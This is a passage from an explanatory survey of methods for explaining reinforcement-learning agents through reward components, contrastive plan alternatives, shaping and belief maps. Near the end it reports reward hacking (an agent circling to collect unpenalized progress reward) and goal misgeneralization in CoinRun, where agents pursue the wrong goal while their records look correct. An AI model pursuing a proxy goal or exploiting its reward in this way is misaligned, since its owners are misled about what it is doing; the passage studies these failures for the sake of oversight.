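In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the reward components shown to participants and tested whether participants understood the agent. None tested whether people with their own criteria could tell from the bars that the reward misstated those criteria. The participants who noticed that the game agent overestimated dangers came closest to doing this, but they found a mistake in what the agent had learned, not in the reward its designers had specified.

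### Who names the components

More recent work uses separate component values for training as well as explanation. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) learns one value function per component to train robots more efficiently, and uses a language model to help adjust the components' weights during training. Explaining such a robot's behaviour would require a record of how the weights changed, since the final weights alone don't show what it learned from. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) presents drQ and both forms of explanation as tools for understanding agents in wireless networks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* also includes work that combines decomposition with policies organized into subtasks to explain both an agent's overall behaviour and its individual actions.

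In these methods, as in drQ, the mathematics doesn't depend on what the components are called. If a designer accidentally swapped the labels "collisions" and "intrusion", drQ would converge to the same values. The proof guarantees that each value is right for the component as coded, but not that the label beside its bar describes that component.

This matters more when a language model chooses the names. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses several cooperating language models to answer questions about a trained agent. If a user asks what the agent is trying to achieve in the long run, one model reads the code of the reward function and rewrites it to return several components with short names instead of a total. The system then simulates what happens next and plots the components over time, and another model describes the plot in words. The system needs a simulator but doesn't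 require retraining the agent.

They tested the system on a standard control problem in which an agent adjusts two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at target levels. The reward penalizes the squared error in each tank's level and the squared change in the pump voltages from one step to the next:

$$r_t = -\big[100\,e_{1,t}^2 + 100\,e_{2,t}^2 + \lVert u_t - u_{t-1}\rVert^2\big].$$

Here $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$ are the errors and $u_t$ is the pair of voltages, all on normalized scales. The sum is easy to split, but its last term is harder to name. Kim and colleagues call it "control effort", and one of the system's published answers uses the same name, saying that the agent "sacrifices some control effort" at first. A plant manager might well take "control effort" to mean how hard the pumps work, and so how much electricity they use. But the term penalizes only changes in voltage, so running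 both pumps at full power all day would incur no penalty under it as long as the voltage stayed constant.

TalkToAgent includes a model that checks the code another model generates. According to the paper, it checks code for both rewards and alternative policies, but its printed instructions mention only alternative policies. With GPT-4.1, the system picked the right type of explanation for 97.5% of 90 example questions. The researchers also measured how often it produced working code for alternative policies, but they report no test of whether it split rewards correctly or named the parts well. A newer model might do both better, but that would still need to be tested.

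A program can do part of the check by confirming that the components add up to the original reward at every step, which would reveal a term that the model had dropped or counted twice. This isn't enough, because a reward can be split in infinitely many ways, as van Seijen and colleagues point out. If the model moved half of the robot's collision penalty into a component named "smooth driving", the sum would still be correct, but every explanation would understate the importance of collisions.

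A designer can find such errors by comparing pairs of recorded deliveries that differ in only one respect. If the only difference is that the robot bumps into a box in one of them, only the collision component should differ. If "smooth driving" differs too, either the reward is split incorrectly or the component is misnamed. For the water tanks, comparing a run at a constant high voltage with one at a constant low voltage would show that "control effort" doesn't respond to how hard the pumps work.

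No program can check whether the owner understands a component's name as the designer does. In the furniture example, "waiting" meant people standing aside for the robot, but an owner who saw only the label might think it meant the robot waiting for people. She would then misread the sign of her own criterion, mistaking a discourtesy for a delay. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which components they have in mind and then formalizing those, so that the components already make sense to them. The designer then writes code to match the owner's words, whereas TalkToAgent uses a language model to find words for existing code.

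## Explaining a whole plan by its effect on each criterion

People are less likely to misunderstand a component's name if the designer writes it down together with its measurement before the agent computes anything. Sukkerd and colleagues' method requires this. The delivery robot then explains its route by comparing it with other routes and stating what the owner would gain and lose on each criterion. Comparing whole routes can show differences that stay hidden when an explanation changes one action and then returns to the same policy.

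Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan first proposed the planning model and the comparisons in *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* (2018). Two years later they gave a full method for computing the alternative routes and tested the explanations on people.

### What the designer declares

A planner needs only one cost for each step. If driving from the lift to the kitchen costs 1.7, the planner can use that number without a record of how much of it comes from time and how much from risk. Sukkerd and colleagues ask the designer for three more things.

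1. The features that affect each attribute. Every location has an area type (public, semi-private or private), and every drive has a distance and an obstacle density.
2. The function $QA_i(s,a)$ for each attribute, written in terms of these features. Travel time depends on distance and speed, and collisions depend on obstacles and speed.
3. The words for each attribute, such as "expected number of collisions" or "somewhat intrusive".

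An owner who doubts that the detour has 0.2 expected collisions can then find the drives that contribute to this figure and the obstacles on each of them. But the designer has to supply all of this information by hand, and the planner can't check it. If a collision probability is wrong, the explanation will be wrong too, even though it uses terms familiar to the owner.

The planner first minimizes the weighted sum of the attributes, as before. It then evaluates each attribute of the resulting policy separately:

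$$J_i^\pi(s) = QA_i(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, J_i^\pi(s').$$

This is like a component Q-value, except that the planner calculates it from the model and keeps it in its own units, before weighting. The bars in the previous section showed points of reward, whereas this robot can report 15 minutes and 0.2 collisions, which the owner can compare with measured times and collision counts.

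### Finding the alternatives

The planner looks for alternatives one attribute at a time. For travel time, it proceeds as follows.

1. Decide how large an improvement to ask for, and subtract it from the current plan's travel time. The result is a limit, $\theta_i$.
2. Keep the original weights on the other attributes, but give travel time only a small weight.
3. Solve the planning problem again, accepting only plans whose expected travel time is within the limit.
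4. Report what the new plan would gain and lose. If no plan is faster than the current one, report that the current route is already the fastest.

The weight on time in step 2 can be small because the limit already guarantees the improvement. The search can then focus on keeping the other attributes low, using the weight on time only to break ties.

The unknowns in this problem are the numbers $x_{sa}$, where $x_{sa}$ is how many times the robot should expect to take action $a$ in state $s$. The key constraint is

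$$\sum_{s,a} x_{sa}\, QA_i(s,a) \le \theta_i.$$

A two-minute drive that the robot makes on every delivery contributes two minutes to this sum, and the same drive made on half of its deliveries contributes one minute. Further constraints ensure that the numbers describe a possible journey. Except at the start and the destination, the robot must leave each state as often as it enters it, and it may use only one action in each state. The one-action limit rules out random mixtures of routes, but it also turns the task into a mixed-integer linear program, which is generally harder to solve than an ordinary linear program.

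In the earlier examples, the direct route takes 10 minutes with 0.6 expected collisions, the middle route 13 minutes with 0.5, the detour 15 minutes with 0.2, and the tour 40 minutes with 0.1. If we ignore intrusiveness and count each collision as 20 minutes, the robot takes the detour. If the planner then searches for a plan at least one minute faster, the direct and middle routes both qualify, and the middle route becomes the alternative because it has fewer expected collisions. If the planner instead searches for a plan with fewer expected collisions than the detour, the tour is the only candidate.

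Sukkerd and colleagues put the results into a fixed template. For the tour, the robot would show the owner another route on a map and explain that taking it would lower the expected number of collisions by 0.1 but make the journey 25 minutes longer. It would then say that it rejected this route because the improvement in safety is not worth the extra time.

From the two comparisons, the owner can work out roughly how the robot weighs collisions against time. The robot rejected the middle route, which would save 2 minutes but add 0.3 collisions, so it must count a collision as equivalent to at least 6.7 extra minutes. It also rejected the tour, so a collision can't count for more than 250 minutes. That range is wide, but she could never have learned the upper limit by watching the robot take the detour every day.

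The search limits one attribute directly, so it can find the middle route, which no weights would select. An owner who wants the fastest route with at most 0.5 collisions would learn from the explanation that such a route exists.

### How the size of the improvement changes the explanation

If the planner requires a saving of five minutes instead of one, only the direct route qualifies, and the explanation compares the detour with that. This choice can determine whether the owner notices that the robot's priorities differ from hers. Suppose she would accept only 10 extra minutes to avoid a collision. With that weighting, the direct route scores 16, the detour 17, the middle route 18 and the tour 41, where lower is better, so she would prefer the direct route. If the explanation compares the detour with the middle route and the tour, she will find both worse and wrongly conclude that the robot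 chose well, even though all the numbers are correct. With the five-minute requirement, she would see the direct route and realize that it suits her better.

Sukkerd and colleagues recommend larger improvements for a different reason, because an owner learns little from two nearly identical plans. But if the target is too large, no plan may meet it. For example, no route saves six minutes. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore also let the planner miss the target, with a penalty for the shortfall, as long as the new plan is no worse than the current one on the attribute being improved.

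The simplest penalty is proportional to the shortfall, which reintroduces a fixed exchange rate. With a target of 9 minutes, the direct route falls short by 1 minute, the middle route by 4 and the detour by 6. If the penalty is $p$ per minute and we ignore the small weight on time, the routes have total costs of $12 + p$, $10 + 4p$ and $4 + 6p$. When $p$ is below 1.6, the detour has the lowest cost, so the planner returns the same plan it was meant to contrast with. Above 1.6 it returns the direct route, and it never returns the middle one. Sukkerd and colleagues suggest penalties that grow faster than the shortfall as another option, but leave the choice of target and penalty open. They also mention that the target could come from the owner's question, such as whether the robot could arrive within 10 minutes.

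### Do the explanations improve people's judgement?

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people for their experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded seven who failed checks on whether they understood the task. The other 99 each saw three delivery plans and judged whether each one was the best available at the prices they had been given, for 297 answers in total. The robot had planned with the same prices in half of the scenarios, and with randomly chosen priorities that didn't match those prices in the other half.

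All participants saw the robot's route on a map, along with its time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also saw explanations with one to three alternatives. Sukkerd and colleagues' coefficients imply roughly the following chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's priorities match the participant's | 68% | 89% |
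| Robot's priorities differ | 44% | 75% |

The paper reports that explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. In their discussion, Sukkerd and colleagues call this 3.8 times "more likely" to be correct, but that confuses odds with probabilities. Going from 44% to 75% makes a correct answer 1.7 times as likely, and going from 68% to 89% makes it 1.3 times as likely. The improvement is still substantial. If we take the 44% as given, the confidence interval corresponds to between 61% and 85% correct answers with explanations.

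The second row of the table matters more to an owner, because she needs to catch a robot with the wrong priorities. Without explanations, participants did no better than chance in these cases. They were also about as confident as when the priorities matched, so low confidence did not alert them to their mistakes. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But even with explanations, participants would typically miss one mismatch in four. Some of these errors may have come from the alternatives shown rather than from the participants, since the alternatives may not have included the best route at a participant's prices.

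It is less clear which part of the explanation helped. Participants without explanations had to find a better route on the map and estimate its totals. Those with explanations received up to three complete alternatives with the differences already calculated, and they could use a calculator to compare the prices. The list of alternatives might have been enough without the sentences about which tradeoffs were worthwhile. A third group that saw only the list would have tested this.

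The participants were also well suited to the task, since they had completed more than 50,000 tasks on the platform and passed a test on applying prices to plans. A more important limitation is that the experimenters gave them their priorities and expressed these in the planner's own attributes. No participant could have noise near the meeting rooms as a priority, or object that a scale of 0, 1 and 3 understates how bad it is to enter a private office. The experiment therefore shows that people can use such explanations to detect wrong weights, but not whether they would detect a missing or badly measured criterion, because neither could occur. An owner who does care about noise might notice the meeting rooms on the map, but the text would compare only time, collisions and intrusiveness.

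### Summarizing many weightings at once

Each explanation so far starts from one plan and shows a few others. An owner who hasn't settled on her weights may first want to know what kinds of plan are possible. The second part of the same project addresses this question. Garlan (2021) presented it in *Model Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, and Wohlrab and colleagues developed it. They ran the planner many times on a larger map of 69 locations, with weights spread evenly over the possible combinations, and obtained 215 policies. They used statistical methods to summarize how the policies differ.

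The first method reduces the many variables that describe a policy, such as its weights, its totals and its decisions at each location, to a few dimensions that capture most of the variation. The weight on intrusiveness distinguished the policies most. The analysis also showed that policies that avoid collisions often do so by driving through more private areas, a conflict the owner might not have expected from her three wishes alone.

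The second method, clustering, groups similar policies. It produced four groups, which Wohlrab and colleagues named by hand: fast, balanced, collision-avoiding and intrusiveness-avoiding. The owner can start by choosing among these four kinds of behaviour instead of looking through 215 policies.

The last method is a decision tree, which shows the weights at which one decision changes. At one private location on the map, policies with a high weight on intrusiveness and a low weight on collisions send the robot on to a public location. With a low weight on intrusiveness and a high weight on time, the robot avoids the private location. With more even weights, such as 0.3 for intrusiveness, 0.3 for collisions and 0.4 for time, it drives on to another private location.

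Wohlrab and colleagues also applied the approach to a simulated fleet of drones that has to detect targets without getting shot down. What the fleet does at one point in its mission depends on the weight given to avoiding destruction. With a weight below 0.82 it descends by two levels, between 0.82 and 0.91 it keeps its altitude, and with a weight above 0.91 it climbs. Somebody tuning the weight by hand could raise it from 0.3 to 0.8, see no change at this point, and easily conclude that the weight had no effect, even though raising it further to 0.92 would make the fleet climb instead of descend.

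Like any normalized weights, these thresholds depend on the scales, as the paper's introductory example shows. One route takes 3.41 units of time and has a collision cost of 1 and an intrusiveness cost of 3. Another takes 4 units of time and has costs of 2 and 0. Wohlrab and colleagues divide each value by the worst one and subtract the result from 1. With equal weights, the second route scores higher, 0.33 to 0.22. If we set the better value on each attribute to 1 and the worse one to 0, the first route scores higher, 0.67 to 0.33. An owner therefore can't convert a threshold of 0.82 into minutes or collisions without knowing the scale.

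Sampling the weights can also leave out policies. Every policy in the collection is the best one for some set of weights, so the middle route could never appear in it, no matter how many weightings the planner tried. The four groups describe what an owner can get by adjusting the weights, but the robot may be able to do more.

The approach takes about a minute on a laptop for the larger map. Wohlrab and colleagues intend it for people learning about the trade-offs before setting the weights, not for explaining decisions while the robot drives. They examined how much information the summaries retain but did not test the summaries on users, and they acknowledge that the plots take expertise to read.

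*A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning* (Nilsson, 2023) presents a simpler tool for this purpose. The user sets the weights and sees the best route on a map, with colours and text that explain how it compares with other routes. Seven people, most with technical backgrounds, solved route-planning tasks by hand and then with the tool, and then rated how much each feature had helped them. Nilsson concludes that the tool reduced their perceived difficulties, especially the problem's complexity. Ratings like these are weak evidence of understanding, because many participants in the study by Amitai and colleagues ranked the most informative explanation last.

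### Which of the owner's limits conflict

Some owners think in terms of limits rather than weights. In *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies*, Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues (2024) let the user list the properties she wants a policy to have, then work out which of them can't hold together. SSP stands for stochastic shortest path, a planning problem in which the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. A property can set an upper limit on an expected cost, such as "at most 14 minutes", or a lower limit on a probability, such as "at least a 90% chance of staying out of private offices".

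One set of properties excludes another if every policy that satisfies the first violates the second. Among the delivery robot's four routes, "at most 12 minutes" excludes "at most 0.5 collisions", because only the direct route is that fast and it has 0.6 collisions. If the owner relaxes the time limit to 14 minutes, the two become compatible, because the middle route satisfies both. The owner can then see which of her wishes she has to give up or weaken, without having to say how many minutes a collision is worth.

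The paper's example is an aircraft that should avoid both a thunderstorm and busy airspace, while the weather sometimes pushes it off course. The best policy for avoiding the thunderstorm succeeds about 78% of the time, but it avoids the busy airspace only 17% of the time. Another policy avoids the storm 75% of the time and the busy airspace 36% of the time. The analysis also shows that no policy with any chance of avoiding the storm can avoid the busy airspace more than 36% of the time.

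To find all such conflicts, the algorithm tests combinations of properties, skipping those whose outcome follows from earlier tests. For example, if the robot can't manage 14 minutes with 0.3 collisions, it can't manage 12 minutes with 0.3 collisions either. The algorithm produces a complete list of the smallest conflicts, which the user can explore by fixing some properties and seeing what they rule out.

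Each test can be very hard. Steinmetz and colleagues study how hard it is to decide whether any policy satisfies two or more properties. The difficulty depends on how compactly the designer describes the task and whether policies may make random choices.

| | Random choices allowed | One fixed action per state |
|---|---|---|
| Every state written out | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Compact description by variables | EXP-complete | NEXP-complete |

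A polynomial-time problem remains manageable as the task grows. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving NP-complete problems, although checking a proposed solution is quick. EXP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, and for NEXP-complete problems, even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. Most realistic tasks have too many states to write out, so they are described compactly, and ordinary planning from such a description is already EXP-complete. For fixed policies, then, explaining the conflicts is harder than finding a plan, unless the classes EXP and NEXP turn out to be the same. A single property doesn't add this difficulty, because the planner can optimize that one quantity and check whether the best value is within the limit.

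Allowing random choices makes the problem easier, but it also changes the explanation. The owner's limits of 12 minutes and 0.5 collisions conflict if the robot has to follow one fixed route, but the random mix of the direct route and the detour described earlier meets both limits on average. An explanation that the two limits are incompatible may therefore be true only because the robot was restricted to a fixed route, which the owner never asked for.

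Steinmetz and colleagues tested their methods on 1,047 planning problems, with a limit of half an hour for each. The most successful method produced complete explanations for 497 of them, while an ordinary planner found the policy most likely to reach the goal in 921. When random choices were allowed, the number of explanations rose to 609. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from having to satisfy several limits at once, and less from the ban on random choices. Steinmetz and colleagues cite an earlier user study that found such explanations helpful for planning without chance, but they did not test their own version on people.

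Such an explanation needs no weights, so it avoids one of the weaker links between the owner's criteria and the robot's behaviour. It still relies on the measurements, because any fault in how the designer counts collisions also affects a limit of 0.5 collisions. It also describes what is possible without explaining why the robot chose its current plan.

### Asking "why not?" and planning by conversation

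The methods above need a model of the task. An agent that learns from experience may not have one, but van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, propose training a second model to predict what each action leads to. When a user asks why the agent didn't go another way, the system builds a policy that follows the user's suggestion for a while and then gradually returns to the agent's own policy. It simulates both policies and reports how their consequences differ, in terms such as "next to a forest" or "in a trap". In a survey, 82 people tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of single actions. The survey asked which explanations people found most helpful, but did not test whether the explanations improved their understanding of the agent.

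The designer chooses the terms for these consequences separately from the reward, so the owner may notice something that the reward leaves out. If the system can recognize that the robot is passing a meeting room, it can mention this even though the reward has no term for noise. But the simplest version simulates only the most likely course of events, which describes risk poorly. Suppose the direct route has three cluttered stretches with a 20% chance of a collision on each. The expected number of collisions is 0.6, but the most likely outcome on each stretch is no collision, so the robot would report none. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that the system could simulate the full range of outcomes instead, and it would have to do so to explain a plan's effect on the owner's safety criterion.

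For agents trained on several objectives at once, *TREX* (2026) reports that explanation methods are still scarce. Most summarize the totals for each objective or point out important situations, but don't explain which patterns of behaviour produce the trade-off. For planned behaviour, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a web tool that lets users pick a question about a plan, such as why it includes a certain action. The tool changes the planning problem to match the question, solves it again and shows the new plan beside the original.

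Other systems let users ask in their own words. *ParetoChat* (2026) is a language-model interface for choosing among solutions with different trade-offs. In one example, a user compares options by cost and delivery time, then asks for something between two of them. The system turns this request into limits on both objectives and searches within them. Sukkerd and colleagues similarly suggested that the target could come from a user's question. The system also records which options the user saved or rejected and how her preferences changed. Such a record could later help someone trace a weight or limit back to a choice the owner made.

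In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a planner computes the conflicts between goals, and a language model explains them in everyday language. The model is instructed to answer only from the computed conflicts and the ways to resolve them, which gives it less room to invent a reason. Another part of the system translates the user's description of a goal into the planner's terms, where mistakes are harder to notice. If an owner asks the robot not to bother people and the model translates this as "avoid private offices", the planner may correctly report that her wishes are compatible, and the robot will then drive through a crowded public corridor.

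## When an explanation in reward terms is true of the policy

When a reward is a sum of named terms, whether an explanation of the policy can be traced back to the owner's criteria depends on six conditions.

1. Every criterion the owner cares about has a named term in the reward.
2. Each term measures its criterion, rather than something that usually goes along with it.
3. The weights express trade-offs that the owner has made or would accept.
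4. Rewards that only help the agent learn have their own terms, marked as such.
5. The component values forecast what the policy now running will do, which those of the Hybrid Reward Architecture do not.
6. The policy's choices depend on those values, so different values would have led to different choices.

The designer can check the first five by reading the reward function, talking to the owner and comparing the component values with what the agent does. The sixth is harder to check because different rewards can produce the same behaviour, and a policy can do well in training for reasons that have little to do with the reward.

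### Different rewards, same behaviour

Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and even changing the ratio between two weights often leaves the route unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a less obvious family of harmless changes in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer picks any function $\Phi(s)$ that assigns a number to each state, called its potential, and adds this reward to every step:

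$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Without discounting, the agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount when it returns. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward never changes which policies are best, whatever the potential and the transition probabilities. Any other change except rescaling can make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Klassen (2016) adds, in lecture slides on the paper, that nearly best policies also stay nearly best.

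A designer who does know the transition probabilities has more freedom to change the reward without changing the robot's behavior, as Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. Suppose the robot hits something on 20% of its drives past a stack of boxes. A penalty of 10 for each collision has the same expected value as a penalty of 2 for each drive past the boxes, so the robot behaves identically under both. But it avoids the boxes because of collisions under the first reward, and because of a penalty for using that stretch of floor under the second. The expected penalties differ only if something in the building changes. If somebody restacks the boxes so that the robot hits them half the time, the expected collision penalty rises to 5 while the penalty for driving past stays at 2.

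Watching the robot for longer doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) finds that several rewards often fit demonstrations and comparisons of behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data. An explanation in reward terms therefore requires the reward function itself, or a record of it.

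### What a large shaping bar means

Shaping rewards of this kind can produce large component values without giving the agent any reason to prefer one action to another. Over an episode of $T$ steps, almost everything in their sum cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it again. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The shaping component therefore has the Q-value

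$$Q_F^\pi(s,a) = -\Phi(s)$$

for every action $a$ and every policy $\pi$. Since the action doesn't appear on the right-hand side, the difference between any two actions is zero.

Suppose the junction is 20 metres from the delivery robot's destination, and the designer sets the potential to minus the distance in metres, without discounting. If the robot goes through the offices, it gets steadily closer and gains 20 points in total. If it takes the corridor, it first moves away to a distance of 25 metres and loses 5 points, then gains 25 on the way in, also a total of 20. A "closeness" row in the earlier junction table would therefore show +20 for both actions. The corridor's total would rise from −16 to 4 and the offices' from −19 to 1, so the corridor would still lead by 3.

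A large shaping bar thus indicates where the agent is, not why it chose its action. The closeness bar also grows with distance from the destination, from 2 at 2 metres to 20 at 20 metres. An owner who saw a long bar could easily conclude that the robot took the corridor because the corridor is close to the destination.

If the shaping bars for two actions differ, either the shaping is wrong or the agent has learned the values inaccurately. If the shaping is wrong, the designer may have used a formula that isn't potential-based, left out the discount factor, or given a non-zero potential to a state in which an episode ends. The Lunar Lander agent's choices seemed to depend on velocity and distance to the pad, so at least one of these faults must have been present. A designer can compare the bars for any pair of actions without knowing the best policy, because they should match under every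 policy.

The potentials of end states are easy to get wrong. Suppose an episode also ends when the robot crashes, and the designer leaves the potential of a crash 5 metres from the destination at −5. A robot that starts at the junction and crashes 5 metres from the destination collects 15 points of shaping reward, while one that crashes at the junction collects none. The shaping reward therefore makes it better to crash near the destination than far from it. Setting the potential of every crash to zero removes this preference, although the last step before a crash 5 metres away then earns 5 points, which looks odd in the log.

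Rewarding progress without penalizing the way back is a more serious mistake. The corridor would then earn 25 points and the offices 20, and driving in circles would earn reward. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

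Correct shaping can still affect what the agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose Q-values start at the potentials instead of at, say, zero. The shaping is equivalent to a first guess about how good each state is. A good guess may be why the robot found the corridor route within its training time. That explains how the robot learned the route, but an owner who asks why it prefers the corridor to the offices wants to know the corridor's advantages.

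### Choosing the most readable reward

Since many rewards have the same best policies, a designer can look for the one that is easiest to read. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues tried this in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). A reward only for reaching the goal is easy to read but gives the agent little to learn from. A designer who knows the value of every state under the best policy can instead use these values as potentials. The best action then also has the highest immediate reward, which makes learning trivial, but the reward is hard to read because nearly every state has its own number.

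Their method looks for a compromise with rewards at only a few states.

1. Work out the best policies for the original reward.
2. For a given set of states, find the reward values that make the best actions stand out most clearly when one looks only a limited number of steps ahead. Every policy that is best for the new reward must also be best for the original.
3. Build up the set one state at a time, each time adding the state that helps most, until it reaches a chosen limit.

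The test used a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms, where the agent's moves did not go as intended 10% of the time. For comparison, hand-written rules picked out five important squares, such as the entrances to the rooms, and gave +1 there for the right actions and −1 for the others. These rewards led the agent to a worse policy, although they seem sensible. When the method set the values for the same five squares, the agent learned to reach the goal properly. Rewards on three squares selected by the method worked about as well.

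However, Devidze and colleagues use the number of rewarded states as a stand-in for readability and did not test whether people understand the result. A short list of rewards can also be readable and still not name any criterion, just as the tables that Abel and colleagues' procedure produces name none. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) later adapts the rewards to the learner's current policy during training. The final reward is then only the last of several that shaped the policy, and an explanation would need the earlier ones too.

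Jenner and Gleave instead start from a reward that is hard to read and search through all potentials for the one that makes it simplest. One version of the search favours rewards close to zero, and another favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. On 10-by-10 grids, they took a reward of 1 for a single goal square and obscured it with shaping, in one case using random potentials. The search recovered something close to the original each time. It was much less successful with rewards learned from examples or comparisons, which stayed noisy. This noise suggests that the learned rewards differ from the intended one by more than harmless shaping.

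For the delivery robot, such a search could remove an undocumented closeness hint. But the simplest equivalent reward may not be the one the owner had in mind. Suppose a robot in a long corridor gets a penalty of 1 for every step, without discounting. Adding a potential of minus the number of steps left changes the penalty to 0 for each step towards the destination and 2 for each step away. The two rewards have the same best policy, but the second is simpler by one of the scores that Jenner and Gleave use, the average of $\log(1+|r|)$ over all possible steps (about 0.55 against 0.69). The owner asked for speed, but she would now read that the robot is penalized for driving in the wrong direction. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing people several simplified versions, which helps here. However, they judged the results by inspection and did not test them on users either.

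### What the values leave out

An owner may want to know what the agent was heading for, as well as what it gained. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that a trained agent's values are not in general enough to determine what it was heading for.

In the counterexample, the agent makes two moves. It starts in state $s_0$ and goes either up to $s_1$ or down to $s_2$, earning nothing. From $s_1$, going up earns 2 and going down earns 1. From $s_2$, going down earns 2 and going up earns 1. There is no discounting, so both first moves have a value of 2, and the agent has two best routes, up twice or down twice. Somebody who knows only that the start has a value of 2 can't tell which route the agent will take. A program trained to predict an agent's future from its values can't tell either, because two agents with the same value at the start may take different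 routes.

Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training is guaranteed to recover the outcome an agent is aiming for. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the example supports. An engineer with the full table of Q-values and a simulator can run the agent and see where it goes, at least if the agent breaks ties in a fixed way. But she still can't see which experience produced the values. Suppose a lift can open onto the north lobby or the south lobby, and the robot's remaining journey is worth −16 from either. The value of taking the lift is then −16 whichever lobby the robot usually reached in training. If the lift has changed since training, a simulation will show the robot reaching the new lobby, even though the value may have been learned entirely from trips to the old one.

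Their solution is to record the missing information during training. Alongside each Q-value, the agent keeps a "belief map" $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$, which estimates how often it will visit every state and take every action there, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates $Q(s,a)$, it also updates the map:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^+)\big].$$

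Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ counts the present visit, $\alpha$ is the same learning rate as for the Q-value, and $a^+$ is the next action with the highest Q-value. The rule is ordinary Q-learning with a count of visits in place of the reward. Multiplying every entry in the map by the reward for that state and action, and adding up the results, therefore gives the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{x,b} \mathbf{H}(s,a)[x,b]\; R(x,b).$$

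The proof is by induction. If the Q-values and the maps all start at zero, the equation holds at the start. If it holds before an update, it also holds afterwards, because multiplying the update for $\mathbf{H}$ by the rewards gives the update for $Q$. The map is therefore an exact account of the visits that went into the value, even while the value is still wrong.

This complements reward decomposition. Replacing $R$ in the equation with the collision term alone gives the collision component's value, and the same map works for every other term. It also works for criteria that have no term, so an owner bothered by noise could ask how many passes by the meeting rooms the corridor's value includes, even though the robot was never rewarded or penalized for noise.

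Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained blackjack agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded play. The second agent stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that this was because its values included far too many cases of going over 21 after another card. Simulating the same agent gives a different result, because a simulation shows what the cards will do rather than what the agent learned from. In a taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes, as in the counterexample.

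The guarantee covers only agents that store their values in a table, and the maps quickly become very large. With 500 states and six actions, there are 3,000 state-action combinations, each with a map of 3,000 entries, or nine million numbers. Neural networks can approximate the maps, but they start from random values, so the proof fails at its first step. Yau and colleagues warn that with such networks the method could attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

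A forecast of visits also differs somewhat from an intention. The robot in the corridor will pass the meeting rooms, but it doesn't go there for that purpose. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a stricter definition, under which an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been at least as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the junction table, the corridor scores −16 and the office route scores −19. If the office route were guaranteed to cause no intrusion, its score would rise to −13, which is better than the corridor's, so avoiding intrusion counts as intended. If it were instead guaranteed to pass the meeting rooms, its score would stay at −19, so passing them was a side effect.

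### Policies that learn a different goal

A policy can do well in training on a correct reward without pursuing what the reward stands for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent trying to get the coin would behave the same way, and earn the same return, as one trying to reach the end.

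The researchers then tested the trained agent in new levels with the coin placed at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept gathering keys in levels that had more than they could use.

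During training, the explanation "it is running right to reach the coin" would have matched the reward, the return and every recorded game, so checking those records could not have shown that it was false. The delivery robot could fail in the same way if all its training deliveries went to the room at the end of the corridor. It might then drive past the correct door when given a package for a room halfway along.

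The bars the owner would then see depend on how the robot chooses its actions. If it picks the action with the highest Q-value, its Q-values have generalised wrongly, and the "delivery" bar for driving on will be large even though no delivery follows. The owner can find this error by comparing the forecast with the outcome. But many agents choose actions with one network and estimate values with another, and use the second only to train the first. Such a robot could drive on even though its bars are accurate and favour stopping at the door, in which case the fifth condition would hold but the sixth would fail.

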